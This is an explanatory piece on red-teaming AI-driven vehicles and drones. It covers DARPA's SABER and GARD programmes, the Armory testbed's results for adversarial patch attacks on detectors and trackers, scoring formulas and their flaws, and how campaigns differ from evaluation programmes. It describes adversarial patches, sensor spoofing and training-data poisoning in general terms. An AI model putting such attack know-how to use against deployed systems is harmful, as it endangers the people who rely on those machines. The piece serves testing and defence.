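Average speed is easy to measure but does not capture all the harm an attack can do. If an attack hides a ditch, the vehicle may keep its normal speed until it drives into it. Bastian's (2025) slides for bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, list vehicle safety among the things an attack may affect, but use speed as the main metric. The result may then depend on how the team scores a run that ends in a crash, so the team should decide this before the trials.

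DARPA divides the participants into three technical teams.

- Technical team 1 consists of contractors. Most develop attack techniques, and one combines these techniques into a shared toolkit.
- Technical team 2 consists of existing research groups that provide the vehicle and the drone.
- Technical team 3 is a government team that plans the exercises, carries out the attacks with the contractors' tools and measures the results.

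The contractors and the government team form the red team, and the machines' owners are the blue team. This lets the people who best know the tools use them in the field. However, the government team also measures the effect of its own attacks, and DARPA acknowledges that the programme's score mainly reflects that team's performance. Having someone outside the red team record speeds and completed missions would remove a source of bias.

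Permission from a vehicle's owner doesn't cover everything connected to the vehicle. A database of training images may sit on another company's server, and a radio signal may reach people outside the site. SABER avoids part of this problem by setting up computing equipment at each exercise, including a working copy of the system that retrains the AI models. The red team can attack this copy without touching equipment that the military or anyone else relies on.

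### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement define what the red team may attack, what methods it may use and when it has to stop. They include the safety precautions that any test on a moving machine needs. SABER also limits how an attack may cause harm.

The red team may gain access by any route, including physical objects, software and radio signals, as long as the harm comes through the AI components. For example, it may alter a sensor's input so that the vehicle steers the wrong way, but it may not bypass the AI and control the steering directly. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) also rules out cyberattacks on the blue team's command-and-control equipment.

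These rules keep the campaign focused on weaknesses that ordinary security tests might miss. But they exclude attacks that a real enemy would be willing to use, such as the 2015 Jeep hack, which didn't involve an AI model. If a SABER exercise finds no way to stop a vehicle, it still hasn't tested the vehicle against this kind of attack.

DARPA also isn't asking contractors to develop or improve defences, though the red team will give the owners feedback. The Military & Aerospace Electronics headline *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) presents one contract as defensive work, but the article describes techniques for assessing vulnerabilities.

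One practical reason to leave out defence is that if the owners repaired the machine after every trial, nobody could tell whether a change in the results came from better attacks or better protection. But the programme's plan includes no trial to confirm that a repair works, so the owners will need to arrange one themselves.

### Starting without credentials

The red team starts an exercise without passwords, model parameters or backdoors in the sensors, and has to gain access as part of the attack. This is the main difference from the white-box experiments that dominate the research literature.

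In the FAQ, however, DARPA promises to test white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box access. Hidden-box access is the most restricted level, and presumably means the attacker can't even submit inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access is hard to reconcile with a rule against handing over the model's parameters in advance. DARPA may plan to release more information for later runs, since it says the red team will receive different amounts to show how much access matters.

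The machine's owners could compare an attack's effect when the team has full knowledge of the model and when it has none to judge how much protection secrecy provides. If the attack slows the vehicle by 30% with full knowledge but by only 5% with none, keeping the model secret provides real protection. If it slows the vehicle by 30% in both cases, secrecy provides very little.

A team has to start with the least access and work upwards, because it can't forget a model it has already studied. But the team also gains experience as it goes, so some of the improvement at the white-box stage may come from practice rather than greater access. Giving a second team full access from the start would help separate the two effects.

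DARPA plans to give the team general information about each machine when the programme starts. The ground vehicle will probably have ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, lidar and radar, while the drone will probably have only the cameras. The team will have to consider several sensors at once, because a vehicle whose camera misses an obstacle may still detect it by lidar.

In a question, a bidder assumed that the ground vehicle comes from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme, but the answer doesn't confirm this. According to DARPA, RACER held its eighth and final experiment at Fort Irwin in California.

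### Developing attacks off site

Between trials, the contractors work at their own sites, usually without the real machine. DARPA may provide a stand-in system, but it tells contractors to be ready to use their own, which could be a similar vehicle, the same type of camera or a publicly available detector.

A stand-in lets the team discard weak attacks without testing them on the target, but an attack that succeeds on the stand-in may fail on the target, as the car-park tests showed. An attack that fails on the stand-in might also still work on the target, and this error is harder to notice because the team has already dropped the attack. The team should therefore include a few discarded attacks in the live trial.

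Simulation can show whether an attack survives changes in distance, viewing angle and light before anyone travels to the test site. DARPA doesn't require it, but the solicitation counts experience in transferring AI from simulation to reality as a possible strength for the contractor that builds the toolkit. The contractor must also minimize how much effect an attack loses between the computer and the real world, for example when somebody prints a pattern and places it outdoors.

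Attacks on training data are harder to rehearse, because they work only if the owners later train a model on the altered data. DARPA says it will test such attacks but won't guarantee that the owners use the data. That is realistic, since an enemy would have no guarantee either. An attack could therefore fail because the altered data had no effect or because the model was never trained on them. The team should check the training records afterwards to find out which.

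### Live trials and revision

Each exercise lasts nine months, with live trials of at least seven days in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In month 1, the government team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. The later trials add the contractors' new techniques. Between trials, the red team studies the results and revises its attacks.

During the trials, the red team can learn from what the machine does but can't discuss it with the blue team. The solicitation calls for conditions as close as possible to real use. A person supervises the machine, so the outcome may depend on whether that person notices something wrong. DARPA plans to study how easily people can detect the attacks.

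A week isn't long. Suppose the ground vehicle completes ten runs a day, or 70 in total. The team uses 35 to measure its normal speed and divides the other 35 among five attacks. If the standard deviation of the speed is 20% of the average, and seven attacked runs show a 10% reduction, the 95% confidence interval for the attacked speed is roughly 75% to 105% of normal. The attack might have done nothing. If the team instead spends all 35 attacked runs on one attack, the interval narrows to about 82% to 98%. It can then be fairly confident that the attack slows the vehicle, but it has learned nothing about the other four. (The numbers of runs and the variation in speed are invented for this example.)

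A sensible compromise is to look for the best attack early in the week and measure it on the remaining days. The early runs shouldn't count in the measurement, because the team chose the attack for doing well in them, and that was partly luck.

#### What changes between trials

DARPA wants to measure how much the red team improves over the nine months, but the test conditions and the software may change too. Bastian's slides describe tests of the ground vehicle in increasingly difficult terrain. The owners may also update their software, especially after receiving feedback. If the vehicle slows down more in month 9 than in month 1, the new attacks may be better, or the vehicle may be easier to confuse on rough ground.

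Repeating the month-1 attack in every later trial would help separate improvements in the red team's attacks from changes in the vehicle or its surroundings. If the old attack slows the vehicle by 10% in month 1 and 25% in month 9, the vehicle or its surroundings have changed. If the old attack still slows it by 10% in month 9 and a new one slows it by 30%, most of the increase is probably due to the red team's improvement.

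The two exercises also differ from each other in the five respects Bastian compares: viewpoint, lighting, sensors, movement and the directions from which an attack can reach the machine. He argues that because the machines are so varied, methods that work on both should apply to new systems. Success on both would be encouraging, but two machines are a small sample. If an attack works on the vehicle and fails on the drone, researchers won't know which of the five differences was responsible, because all five changed together.

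### How SABER scores the red team

DARPA combines damage, time and cost in one measure of the red team's effectiveness. The solicitation calls it ARTE, and Bastian's slides call it $R$:

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the machine's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If the vehicle normally averages 5 metres per second and an attack reduces this to 4, $P$ is 0.8. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of generating and delivering the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights $\theta$ reflect the importance of each quantity and add up to 1. A more damaging, faster or cheaper attack lowers the sum and so raises $R$.

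DARPA expects $R$ to exceed its month-1 value by 10% in month 3, 20% in month 6 and 40% in month 9. It hasn't published the weights, which may differ between exercises. After the baseline trials, it will decide how to scale time and cost. The table uses weights of one third each, then weights of 0.8 for performance and 0.1 each for time and cost.

| Attack | $P$ | $T$ | $C$ | $R$, equal weights | $R$, mostly damage |
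|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| More damaging, faster and cheaper | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.25 | 1.37 |
| Only faster and cheaper | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.15 |

With equal weights, both improved attacks raise the score by 21%, enough to meet the month-6 target, even though one of them slows the vehicle no more than the baseline attack did. Cutting $T$ to 0.6 and $C$ to 0.5 would raise the score by 45% and meet the final target, also without any added damage. When damage has most of the weight, the two attacks differ clearly, raising the score by 26% and 6%.

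An assessment of an attack should include time and cost, because an enemy is more likely to use an attack that takes ten minutes than one that takes a month. DARPA also says it wants the score to show a range of trade-offs instead of a single best solution. But the formula has no minimum level of damage. Doing nothing takes no time, costs nothing and leaves $P$ at 1, so if the scaling sets $T$ and $C$ to 0, the score is $1/\theta_P$, or 3 with equal weights. An attack that stops the vehicle completely at the maximum time and cost scores $1/(\theta_T+\theta_C)$, or 1.5 with equal weights. The complete stop scores higher only if $\theta_P$ exceeds one half.

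DARPA could prevent this by counting only attacks that reduce performance by a specified amount. It should also publish $P$, $T$ and $C$ separately, because the combined score doesn't show whether the attacks became more harmful or only cheaper.

#### A reversed measure for the drone

Bastian's slides define $P$ as $N/B$, where $B$ is the machine's performance without an attack and $N$ its performance with one. For the ground vehicle, both are average speeds. For the drone, however, the slides use the mission success rate as $B$ and the mission failure rate as $N$. The table shows what happens if the drone normally completes 80% of its missions.

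| Missions completed under attack | $P$ from success rates | $P$ from the slides' labels |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, so no effect | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| None | 0 | 1.25 |

The failure rate in the slides is probably a labelling mistake. With the slides' labels, a more damaging attack raises $P$ and lowers the red team's score, and $P$ can exceed 1, although the solicitation requires it to lie between 0 and 1. The solicitation's metric table lists only the 10%, 20% and 40% targets, but the accompanying text defines $P$ as performance with the attack divided by performance without it, and describes the drone exercise as aiming to reduce the success rate.

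The slides also describe $1/R$ as a proxy for operational security risk, which is backwards too. In the earlier example with equal weights, making the attack more damaging, faster and cheaper raises $R$ but lowers $1/R$ from 0.97 to 0.80, so $1/R$ would indicate less risk as the danger increased.

Even $R$ is a poor measure of risk on its own. Risk also depends on how likely an enemy is to try the attack and how serious the consequences would be. $R$ can also rise by 40% over nine months because the red team has better tools, even though the vehicle's vulnerability hasn't changed.

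### The report and the programme's status

The last two months of the SABER plan are for packaging the tools and writing up the methods and lessons. A useful campaign report also covers the attacks that failed and gives the team's level of access for each attempt. If the report omits failed attacks, the system's owners can't tell whether the team tried an attack and failed or never tried it.

DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the contracts in the public record began on 1 February 2026, after the solicitation drew 51 bids. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* lists a contract worth up to $4,699,075 for Lockheed Martin, and HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* lists one worth up to $3,888,370 for BAE Systems. Both run until 31 January 2028. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attack techniques and take part in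 field tests, with Scientific Systems Company as a partner. The three contracts total up to about $12.6 million.

If DARPA has kept to the planned schedule, counted from February, the ground exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, with trials in June, August, November and February. The drone exercise would follow from March to November 2027. Two ground-vehicle trials would have taken place by early October 2026, but DARPA doesn't appear to have announced either one or published any results.

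Much of the work is classified, so public silence doesn't mean the programme is behind schedule. People need a security clearance to attend the trials, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish anything about their work. Any results that outsiders eventually see may leave out the most serious weaknesses, which would make the machines look safer than the red team found them.

### What success and failure show

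A successful campaign proves that a path to harm exists. The Jeep demonstration, for example, proved that the car could be attacked remotely.

The proof holds only under the conditions of the test, including the team's level of access. When SABER's red team has to gain its own access, one trial can show both whether an outsider could get in and what harm would follow.

No campaign can prove that a system is free of weaknesses. Fiat Chrysler's recall dealt with the weakness demonstrated in the Jeep, but the demonstration couldn't show whether the car had others. A campaign that finds no weaknesses doesn't show that none exist, since the team may have lacked the time, the tools or the right idea.

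How reassuring a failed campaign should be depends on the team's skill. Let $e$ be the probability, before the campaign, that a workable attack exists, and $d$ the probability that the team would find one if it did. If the team finds nothing, the probability that an attack exists becomes

$$\Pr(\text{attack exists} \mid \text{none found}) = \frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d) + (1-e)}$$

Suppose experts think there is an 80% chance that a workable attack exists. If the team had a 50% chance of finding it, an unsuccessful campaign lowers that estimate only to 67%. If the team had a 90% chance, the estimate falls to 29%.

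Nobody knows $d$ exactly, but the machine's owners can test the team by planting a weakness and seeing whether the team finds it. A team that misses it has probably missed others. Finding it is weaker evidence of skill, because a planted weakness may be easier to find than one that nobody knows about.

Under SABER's targets, DARPA expects the red team to become 40% more effective between the first and last trials of each exercise, which is a good reason to interpret failed attacks cautiously. A vehicle that withstands every attack in month 1 may fail in month 9 with the same software, because the attackers have had eight more months to work on it.

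## How evaluation programmes differ from campaigns

Researchers run evaluation programmes to compare how well different vehicles resist attack. A campaign such as SABER can show that one team slowed one vehicle, but it can't support that comparison, because a rival tested in a separate campaign would face different attacks, terrain and weather.

Evaluation programmes start by fixing a threat model, a common set of scenarios and a scoring method. They then connect every system or defence to a shared harness, software that presents each entrant with the same cases, applies the attacks and records the measurements. They repeat the exercise in rounds and publish the scores side by side.

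### GARD, a contest between defences

DARPA funded a programme of this kind before SABER. Its 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, set out four years of work on defences against inputs designed to mislead a trained model. DARPA planned evaluations twice a year, with scenarios getting harder across the three phases.

The call barred organisations from winning contracts both to build defences and to test them, and a government evaluator designed the scenarios and ran the evaluations. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, counted about 15 partners in an interview for *Episode 6* of the Open Source Initiative's podcast. Universities developed most of the defences, while companies such as IBM, MITRE and Two Six Technologies did most of the work on testing. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology worked together on one defence team.

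No one in GARD played an attacker who was free to use any method. The testbed contractor reproduced attacks from the research literature and adapted them to each scenario, and DARPA ruled that inventing new ones was out of scope. Every defence therefore faced a known set of attacks, which grew as researchers published more. But published attacks can be poor, as Wang and colleagues showed when they redesigned stop-sign attacks. A programme restricted to the published versions would have found no failures in the simulated cars.

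#### Two scores for each defence

DARPA defined two main scores from four measurements of accuracy:

$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P}, \qquad \text{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

$N$ is the system's accuracy with no attack and no defence. Under attack, its accuracy is $P$ with no defence, $B$ with an established defence and $M$ with the new defence. The defence figure of merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. The defence improvement over baseline defence (DIBD) is the accuracy the new defence recovers divided by the accuracy the established defence recovers.

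Suppose a detector's accuracy falls from 80% to 40% under attack, and rises to 50% with the established defence and 60% with the new one. DFOM is 20/40, or 0.5, and DIBD is 20/10, or 2. These scores would have met the targets for the first phase but not the second.

| Phase | DFOM target | DIBD target, images | DIBD target, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
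| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

The last target, a DIBD of 100, is odd because a new defence can normally reach it only if the established defence recovers 1% or less of the loss. Dividing DFOM by DIBD gives that share, $(B-P)/(N-P)$, and DFOM normally can't exceed 1. If the established defence recovers 20%, even a perfect new defence would score only 5.

### What Armory's tests found

GARD's testbed was Armory, a software platform by Two Six Technologies. DARPA (2021) presented it as a way for researchers to test defences against known attacks and alter the scenarios to see whether a defence works repeatedly. Attacks and defences in Armory are interchangeable, and a configuration file specifies which ones to combine.

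Several scenarios in Armory's *Scenarios* use images or video from the CARLA driving simulator. Each scene contains a plain green panel, and the attacker may put any pattern on it but can't change the rest of the scene. Lighting data lets the software shade the pattern as if someone had printed it and stood it in the street. In two scenarios, a tracker follows one or several pedestrians. In others, a detector looks for objects at street level or from a drone-like overhead view. These are open-loop, component-level tests, so no simulated drone flies and no car responds to what the detector reports.

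DARPA doesn't appear to have published scores for the GARD teams' own defences, but Armory's documentation gives baseline results for standard models in *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* and *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*. The table shows scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for undefended models that process ordinary colour images, under the most damaging attack listed for each task.

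| Task | Cases | What the score measures | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level detection | 20 images | Finding objects without false detections | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Overhead detection | 15 images | Finding objects without false detections | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Tracking one pedestrian | 20 videos | Overlap between the predicted and true positions | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Tracking several pedestrians | 20 videos | Finding people and following each one | 0.55 | 0.32 |

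The attacks clearly worsened the performance of all four models, although 15 or 20 cases per task are too few for precise estimates. Much of the harm to the detectors came from false detections, which might make a car brake unnecessarily. At street level, the attack raised the share of objects that the detector missed from 16% to 40%, and the number of false detections per image from about 4 to 43.

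#### A defence that sometimes made things worse

The documentation also gives results for JPEG compression, a simple defence that discards fine detail from an image before the model processes it. In one street-level test of a detector that used both colour images and depth measurements, compression recovered 89% of the score lost to an attack called Robust DPatch, but only 18% of the score lost to the stronger Adversarial Patch. A programme that tested only Robust DPatch would have made compression look like an excellent defence.

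With colour images alone, compression lowered scores. The street-level detector scored 0.72 under Robust DPatch without compression and 0.64 with it. In the test with several pedestrians, compression cut the tracker's score from 0.55 to 0.42 when there was no attack, a bigger loss than Robust DPatch caused on the undefended tracker.

DIBD is also misleading when the baseline is harmful. If $B$ is 0.64 and $P$ is 0.72, the denominator is −0.08. A new defence that raises the score to 0.76 then has a DIBD of −0.5, while one that lowers it to 0.52 has a DIBD of 2.5 and appears to beat the second-phase target for images. DFOM is negative for the second defence, which reveals the mistake, so researchers should report both DIBD and DFOM, along with the four measurements used to calculate them.

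Armory's results are missing some entries, including the one for compression against Adversarial Patch when the detector uses colour images alone. That attack improves its pattern by tracing how small changes to it would affect the detector's output, and it couldn't trace them through the compression software. The missing result reflects a limit of this attack and is not evidence that compression works as a defence.

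### What became of the platform

GARD wound down in 2024. In March of that year, DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported that some of GARD's tools had gone to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the US military. A DARPA official said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences, but outsiders can't check this claim without the scores.

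According to Two Six Labs' *open source strategy*, the company copied Armory in 2023 for JATIC, the CDAO's test programme, and expected the copy to replace the original. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists Armory among the office's testing tools. According to a notice on the original, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, the original is reserved for GARD's own teams and everyone else should use the successor, armory-library.

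Draper told the Open Source Initiative that he hoped an active international community would continue the work without DARPA's money. Armory's public record shows little sign of one. Ecosyste.ms counted no changes to the original in the preceding year, and in October 2025 the newest release of its successor, *armory-library*, listed on piwheels was from June 2024. The military may still use and update its own copy. By contrast, the Linux Foundation's AI and data group maintains the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the library of attacks and defences on which Armory relies. HEART, another JATIC tool, packages a selection of the toolbox's methods for testers.

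Reusing GARD's data also took extra work. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the set-up of GARD's seventh evaluation with one change. GARD had pasted patterns onto finished images, but the new study had CARLA render them as part of the scene. The released images lacked the simulator data needed for this, so the researchers had to rebuild every scene.

### The two methods side by side

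The table describes typical cases. SABER, for example, is a pair of campaigns with a common scoring formula.

| | Campaign | Evaluation programme |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Can an adversary achieve this goal against this machine? | Which systems or defences do best under the same attacks? |
| Choice of target | One machine that somebody uses or plans to use | Any entrant that works with the harness |
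| Freedom to adapt | The team changes its attack whenever it learns something | The organisers set the attacks, or limits on them, before each round |
| Access | Whatever the rules allow and the team can gain | The same stated access for every entrant |
| Sampling of cases | The team looks for the worst case | The organisers choose cases to represent a stated range |
| Metric | Progress towards the adversary's goal | One set of scores for all entrants |
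| Stopping rule | The team reaches the goal or runs out of time | Every entrant has completed every case |
| Simulation and hardware | Simulation for preparation, the real machine for the result | Mostly recorded data and simulation, with some physical tests |
| Output | A demonstrated path to harm and a list of failed attempts | A table of comparable scores |
| Who acts on it | The machine's owner | Developers, buyers and funders |

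#### Why programmes use more simulation

On a track, the second car never meets quite the same conditions as the first, because the sun has moved and the tyres have warmed up. Simulated cases can be identical for every entrant, which also makes a comparison more precise. Suppose researchers compare two robots by their average stopping distance over $n$ cases each. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation for both robots and $\rho$ the correlation between their results across cases, the variance of the difference is

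$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2)=\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

The correlation $\rho$ between two robots' results is zero when each is tested on separate cases and usually positive when they share cases, because a condition such as a slippery slope is hard for both. At a correlation of 0.8, testing both robots on the same 100 cases measures the difference between them as precisely as testing each on 500 separate cases.

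DARPA wanted each phase of GARD to include at least one physical scenario rather than rely on simulation alone. APRICOT, one of the public resources on DARPA's GARD page, is a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed attack patterns in real surroundings. The patterns had to be printed and photographed only once, and every detector could then process the same images. However, fixed photographs don't allow closed-loop testing, in which a system's actions change what its camera sees next.

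A campaign ends with tests on the real machine because its conclusions are about that particular machine. The machine's owner needs to know what happens with its actual camera, current software and human supervisor.

### One delivery robot, two results

Imagine a small robot that carries parcels along pavements and crosses side roads by itself. When it is unsure, it stops and asks a remote operator for help. (The robot and all the numbers here are invented.)

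The company that runs it hires a red team for three weeks. The goal is to keep the robot from completing deliveries on one route, without touching it or entering the company's network. The team first tries altered road signs, which do nothing, because the robot relies on a map. It then notices that the robot stops whenever its camera and lidar disagree about an obstacle. A printed board beside one kerb causes such a disagreement, and the remote operator, who sees only the camera image, keeps telling the robot to wait. The team stops changing the board and makes 12 final runs. It reports:

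> At the Mill Road kerb, with software version 4.1, a printed board delayed the robot for more than ten minutes in 9 of 12 runs.

The company can act on this at once by giving operators the lidar data. It can't treat 75% as the robot's failure rate elsewhere, because the team picked the kerb and the board for their effect. Even for that kerb, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 43% to 95%.

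A city that wants to license delivery robots enters the same machine in an evaluation programme with five others. Each robot's software crosses 200 simulated side roads twice, once beside an ordinary board and once beside a board with a published attack pattern. A crossing counts as complete if the robot reaches the other side within a minute without entering the path of a vehicle. The programme's report on the robot reads:

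> The attack pattern reduced completed crossings from 95% to 80%, the second-largest fall among six robots.

The city can use this result to compare robots, which it couldn't do with the red team's report. But the simulator has no remote operator, so the programme could not have found the ten-minute delay, and a robot with a perfect score might have the same problem at Mill Road.

### Where the line blurs

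US defence testers use a sequence that starts with cooperation and ends with an attack. DARPA's 2025 slides for SABER bidders reproduce six phases from a Defense Department guidebook on cybersecurity testing:

1. Understand the cybersecurity requirements.
2. Characterise the ways in which an attacker could reach the system.
3. Identify vulnerabilities cooperatively.
4. Carry out adversarial tests during development.
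5. Carry out a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment.
6. Carry out an adversarial assessment.

In a cooperative assessment, the testers work openly with the people responsible for the system and try to list its weaknesses. In an adversarial assessment, they behave like an enemy and show what an attack would do to the mission. It makes sense to do the cooperative assessment first, because a red team's time is expensive and the owners shouldn't use it on faults that an open inspection would reveal. The owners can also compare the results, and if the adversarial team succeeded through a weakness that the cooperative team missed, the inspection needs improving.

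According to the slides, no equivalent sequence existed for AI in March 2025. Testers identified vulnerabilities in isolation, and the later phases were missing. SABER belongs at the adversarial end of the sequence DARPA wants to build. DARPA's *HR001125S0009 SABER* defines operational testing as testing in an environment that closely matches real deployment, with a red team acting as the adversary. By this definition, a campaign can be one stage of an official test programme.

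NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) also combines the methods. Its three levels are model testing, red-teaming and field testing with people who use the system. Robot testers could borrow this design, but ARIA's pilot covered applications of large language models and so provides no evidence about robots. For the delivery robot, the three levels might be the simulated crossings, the red team's three weeks of work, and a month of ordinary deliveries in which testers record how pedestrians and operators respond.

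### The dispute over what AI red-teaming should be

Researchers disagree about which form AI red-teaming should take, because the term covers such different exercises. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) that it should grow out of cyber red-teaming, in which a team emulates a realistic adversary under formal rules of engagement. Their main reason is that attackers take the easiest route, whether the weakness lies in the AI or in ordinary software, so a team that tests only the model isn't emulating them.

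Sinha and colleagues support this with a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported agreeing on scope and rules beforehand, scanning the system or exploiting its conventional software, and none of the cyber papers reported exploiting an AI component. The literature is therefore divided, though teams may do more than they write up.

The opposing view, as Sinha and colleagues describe it, is that AI is fundamentally different from software. Its supporters want separate centres for reporting AI vulnerabilities and separate reward schemes for finding them, and fear that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. They have a point about repairs, since a programmer can often fix a software fault with a small change, whereas researchers have studied images designed to deceive AI models for over a decade without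 finding a general solution. Sinha and colleagues accept this difference but reply that cybersecurity also has faults that nobody can fully repair, which defenders manage by making attacks harder.

For machines that move, Sinha and colleagues have the better argument. They point out that secure components can combine into an insecure system, and that good controls can secure a system whose components are insecure. Both happen in the examples already described. The delivery robot's camera, lidar and operator each responded reasonably, but together they left it stranded. In the stop-sign studies, trackers kept the cars safe even though the cars' detectors failed.

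Microsoft's red team drew a related distinction between AI red-teaming and safety benchmarking in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). A benchmark measures predefined harms, while a red team can look for new ones in a particular setting. The team also concluded that attackers often don't need the kind of mathematical optimisation used in GARD's patch attacks, because simpler methods work. It tested generative AI products, so how often simpler methods work against robots remains open.

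Feffer, Sinha and colleagues made the strongest demand for more structure in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024). They found that exercises called red-teaming differed in purpose, target, setting and what happened to the results. They warned that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on security theatre, and proposed a common list of questions for organisers to answer. Three of the five researchers, including Sinha, later signed the 2025 position paper, so the two demands are evidently compatible. A red team can choose its attacks freely and still report its access, time, costs and failures in a standard form. But standard reports won't make two campaigns comparable in the way that shared cases do, because the teams still differ in skill.

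### Turning a finding into a fixed test

A campaign's finding is most useful to others once they can run it as a test. For the board at Mill Road, converting the finding into a test could take five steps.

1. Remove whatever the failure doesn't need. If the robot also stops beside a plain board of the same shape, the printed pattern is irrelevant.
2. Define failure by its consequence, in this case a delay of more than ten minutes.
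3. Turn the one case into a family. Eight boards at five kerbs in five kinds of light make 200 cases.
4. Check the test itself. Software version 4.1 should fail some of the cases, and the robot should pass when there is no board.
5. Keep some of the cases secret.

Without the third step, the company could pass by making the robot ignore that one board. The fourth step guards against a test that gives the same result whatever the robot does, a fault Chen found in many tests for software vulnerabilities.

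The simulator now also needs to include a remote operator, because the delay can't occur without one. A simple model of the operator might send a wait command whenever the camera image shows an obstacle. Real operators vary, so the company should compare the model with recorded decisions before trusting the results.

Converting the finding to a fixed list of cases also loses the ability to follow up on observations, which is how the red team found the board while watching the robot. The resulting test is worth running after every software update to check whether an old weakness has returned, but it doesn't show whether there is a new one.

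### When developers tune to the test

Once developers know the test cases, scores rise faster than safety does. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of its software on 50 public crossings, and each version would complete 80% of all possible crossings. If their results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 90% by luck, and the company will keep that version and report its score. The inflation is smaller when the versions are similar, because they tend to fail on the same cases, and larger when the company tries more versions.

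A secret set of cases shows when a system has been fitted to the public ones. If the robot completes 98% of 200 public crossings but only 82% of 200 secret ones drawn from the same range, the gap is 16 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the 82% is the more reliable figure. The secret set also becomes less reliable with use, because developers learn a little from every score they receive. Organisers can limit the number of attempts and replace the cases between rounds, although scores from different rounds are then harder to compare. Running one unchanged reference system in every round shows how much harder or easier the new cases are.

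GARD's defence teams knew the scenarios well in advance and could help shape them. This helped them prepare for several kinds of attack, but also gave them time to tune their defences to those scenarios.

Armory partly addresses the problem of developers tuning defences to a fixed attack. The printed patterns in APRICOT never change, so a developer can train a detector to recognise them. A later set, Dynamic APRICOT, contains photographs of real green panels, on which the software can place a new pattern for each detector. The organisers hold the attacker's limits constant but let the attack vary, so tuning to one pattern gains a developer very little. A defence can still exploit a blind spot in the method that generates the patterns, as JPEG compression did with Adversarial Patch.

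The company can hire a second red team to find out whether its robot has become safer or only better at the test. That team should receive the repaired robot and the original goal, but should not have to use a board.
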